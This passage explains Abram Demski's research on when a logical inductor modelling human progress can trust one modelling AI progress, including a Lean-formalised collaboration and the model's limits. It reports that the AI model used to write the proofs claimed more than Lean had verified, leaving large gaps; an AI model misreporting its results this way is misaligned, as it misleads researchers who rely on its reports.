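Demski has since given these questions about decision theory a lower priority. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective fellows of a research mentoring programme, describes his current model, in which one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress. Demski asks when the first should trust the second, and he considers this model closer to what happens at leading AI companies. The learners revise their credences in the ordinary way instead of acting on their earliest ones.

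A learner's reason for trusting its later self does not give it a reason to trust another learner. The argument that today's price matches the expected later price relies on a trader who sells φ to a learner and later buys it back from the same learner. No such trade links two learners, because the first does not buy or sell at the second's prices. The human learner therefore needs another reason to trust the AI learner, such as its record on questions that proofs have since settled. Moral questions are harder, because people are often unsure of the right answers themselves. Demski hopes the model will also clarify how people should give an AI system feedback in such cases.

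In 2026 Demski and Anson Berns began to translate Dorst and colleagues' results into this setting, so that "let the expert decide" becomes a criterion for when one inductor may trust another. They then tested particular designs against it, with Berns concentrating on showing which designs fail and Demski on showing which pass. They worked mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

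Lean verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the researchers meant. Demski had not yet read the formal statements when he released the material, and he and his collaborator had already found several large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified. He was rewriting the results by hand to make sure he understood them. Until he finishes, the criterion is the clearest part of the project, and the project's results about particular designs are best treated as leads to check.

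Demski also lists ways the model is too simple. It leaves out updateless reasoning and predictions that come true because someone believes them, like those of the yoga student. It also covers only what an AI system should aim at, not whether training would produce a system with that aim. A theorem in this model could give conditions under which trust would be justified, but someone would still have to show that a real system meets them.

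The self-trust theorem doesn't change a logical inductor's consistency, ω-consistency or lack of compositionality. It replaces naive reflection with graded trust in later credences. The 2025 tiling theorem replaces naive reflection with the assumptions that credences are coherent and the decision rule is known. It leaves open the question of ω-consistency.
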